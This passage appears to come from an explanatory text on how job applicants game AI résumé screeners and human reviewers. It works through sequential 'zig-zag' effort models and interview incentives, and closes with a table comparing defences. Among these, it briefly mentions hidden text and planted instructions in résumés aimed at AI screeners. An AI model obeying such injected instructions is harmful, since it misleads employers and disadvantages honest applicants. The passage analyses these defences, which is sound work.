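A person can check some of what software misses. In the earlier two-reader example, hidden text was less worthwhile when both an AI and a person had to accept the same letter. Many employers instead ask for something new at each stage, such as a résumé for the software and then an interview with a manager, and applicants can exploit this.

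*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) showed that passing several tests one after another can take less effort than passing them all at once. Its example can represent an application with two features, keywords k and personal detail d, both starting at 0. Suppose the AI accepts the application if 4k − 3d is at least 1, so it rewards keywords and penalises personal detail, while a human reviewer accepts it if d is at least 1. The effort of a change is the straight-line distance between the old and new values of (k, d).

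The applicant has to raise k and d to 1 to satisfy both tests with one text, which takes a total effort of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come in sequence, the applicant can raise k to 0.25, pass the AI, and then raise d to 1 for the interview, for a total effort of 1.25. Someone limited to an effort of 1.3 would pass in sequence but not with a single text. Cohen and colleagues call this a *zig-zag* strategy. They show that the saving can be arbitrarily large when the tests require changes in nearly opposite directions.

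Applicants gain nothing from zig-zagging, or changing their writing between tests, if more of any feature never hurts them on any test. This condition fails when an AI rewards repeated phrases and a person dislikes them. An employer can prevent zig-zagging by having the person judge the same document the AI read. The order of the tests can also matter. If the person came first in this example, the applicant could do no better than 1.41.

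Applicants in the model know every test and the order in which they come. Someone who doesn't know whether an AI will screen the résumé can't safely leave out the personal detail, because a person might read it first. To be sure of passing, this applicant has to satisfy both readers with one text, which takes 1.41 units of effort. Keeping the reader secret makes zig-zagging harder, but it also requires more effort from qualified people who need to adjust their applications.

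If the employer can't prevent zig-zagging, it can raise every bar by the applicants' full budget. With a budget of 1.3, the person would require d to be at least 2.3, and the AI would require 4k − 3d to be at least 7.5. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this keeps out everyone unqualified while accepting as many qualified people as possible. It still excludes some qualified people, such as an applicant with k = d = 1, who just meets the original standards but would now need a budget of about 2.9 to pass.

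Surprisingly, once the employer has raised the passing thresholds, it does better to test applicants in sequence than to test everything at once. No unqualified applicant can pass either way, but sequential tests take less effort to pass, so more qualified applicants get through.

The human stage is more useful if it tests something that polished writing can't supply. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* models a recruiter who sees how many papers an applicant has and then holds an interview to test understanding. Applicants can study their field deeply or use AI to produce papers without understanding it. Those who understand always pass the interview, while those who don't fail with probability τ. If a job is worth W and deep study costs δ more than relying on AI, a strong applicant who would have many papers either way gains from deep study when

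W − δ ≥ (1 − τ)W, or τW ≥ δ

With W = 1 and δ = 0.3, the interview has to catch at least 30% of those who lack understanding to make studying worthwhile. An interview can meet that threshold and still leave the recruiter with a mixed group. Suppose 20% of applicants have many papers and understand their field, 50% have many papers without understanding it, and the interview catches 60% of the second group. Then only half of those who have many papers and pass the interview understand their field.

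The result also depends on how recruiters use the interview. If they hire anyone with many papers, the interview has no effect and nobody studies deeply. If they assume that no applicant understands the subject, they hire nobody, so applicants have no reason to study and the assumption comes true. A human stage therefore encourages real improvement only if the person's judgement can change the outcome and applicants expect it to. Applicants know that a person will conduct the interview, so they can prepare for it without guessing who read their résumé.

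### How the defences compare

The table compares the defences against three kinds of tailoring. Where no study has tested a combination, the entry is an inference from how the defence works.

| Defence | Hidden text | Visible gaming | Real improvement | When applicants don't know who reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-ticket rewriting | No protection, since the original still counts | Narrows differences in polish but keeps false claims | Still counts | Helps those who wrote for a person |
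| Less weight on text | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Counts less if it appears only in the text | Differing guesses about the reader can make text less reliable |
| Removing undisplayed text | Stops what the filter finds | No effect | No effect | Works the same |
| Fencing off the résumé | May stop instructions, but not hidden skills | No effect | No effect | Works the same |
| Training against foreign instructions | Stops some attacks | No effect on ordinary claims | Some honest applicants lose out | Works the same |
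| AI, then a person, reading the same text | The person may notice it | The text has to satisfy both | Counts if both recognise it | Applicants have reason to write for both |
| AI screen, then an interview that tests skill | Can pass the screen but doesn't help in the interview | Can pass the screen but helps little in the interview | Rewarded if the interview is accurate enough and affects the decision | Applicants can still prepare for the interview |
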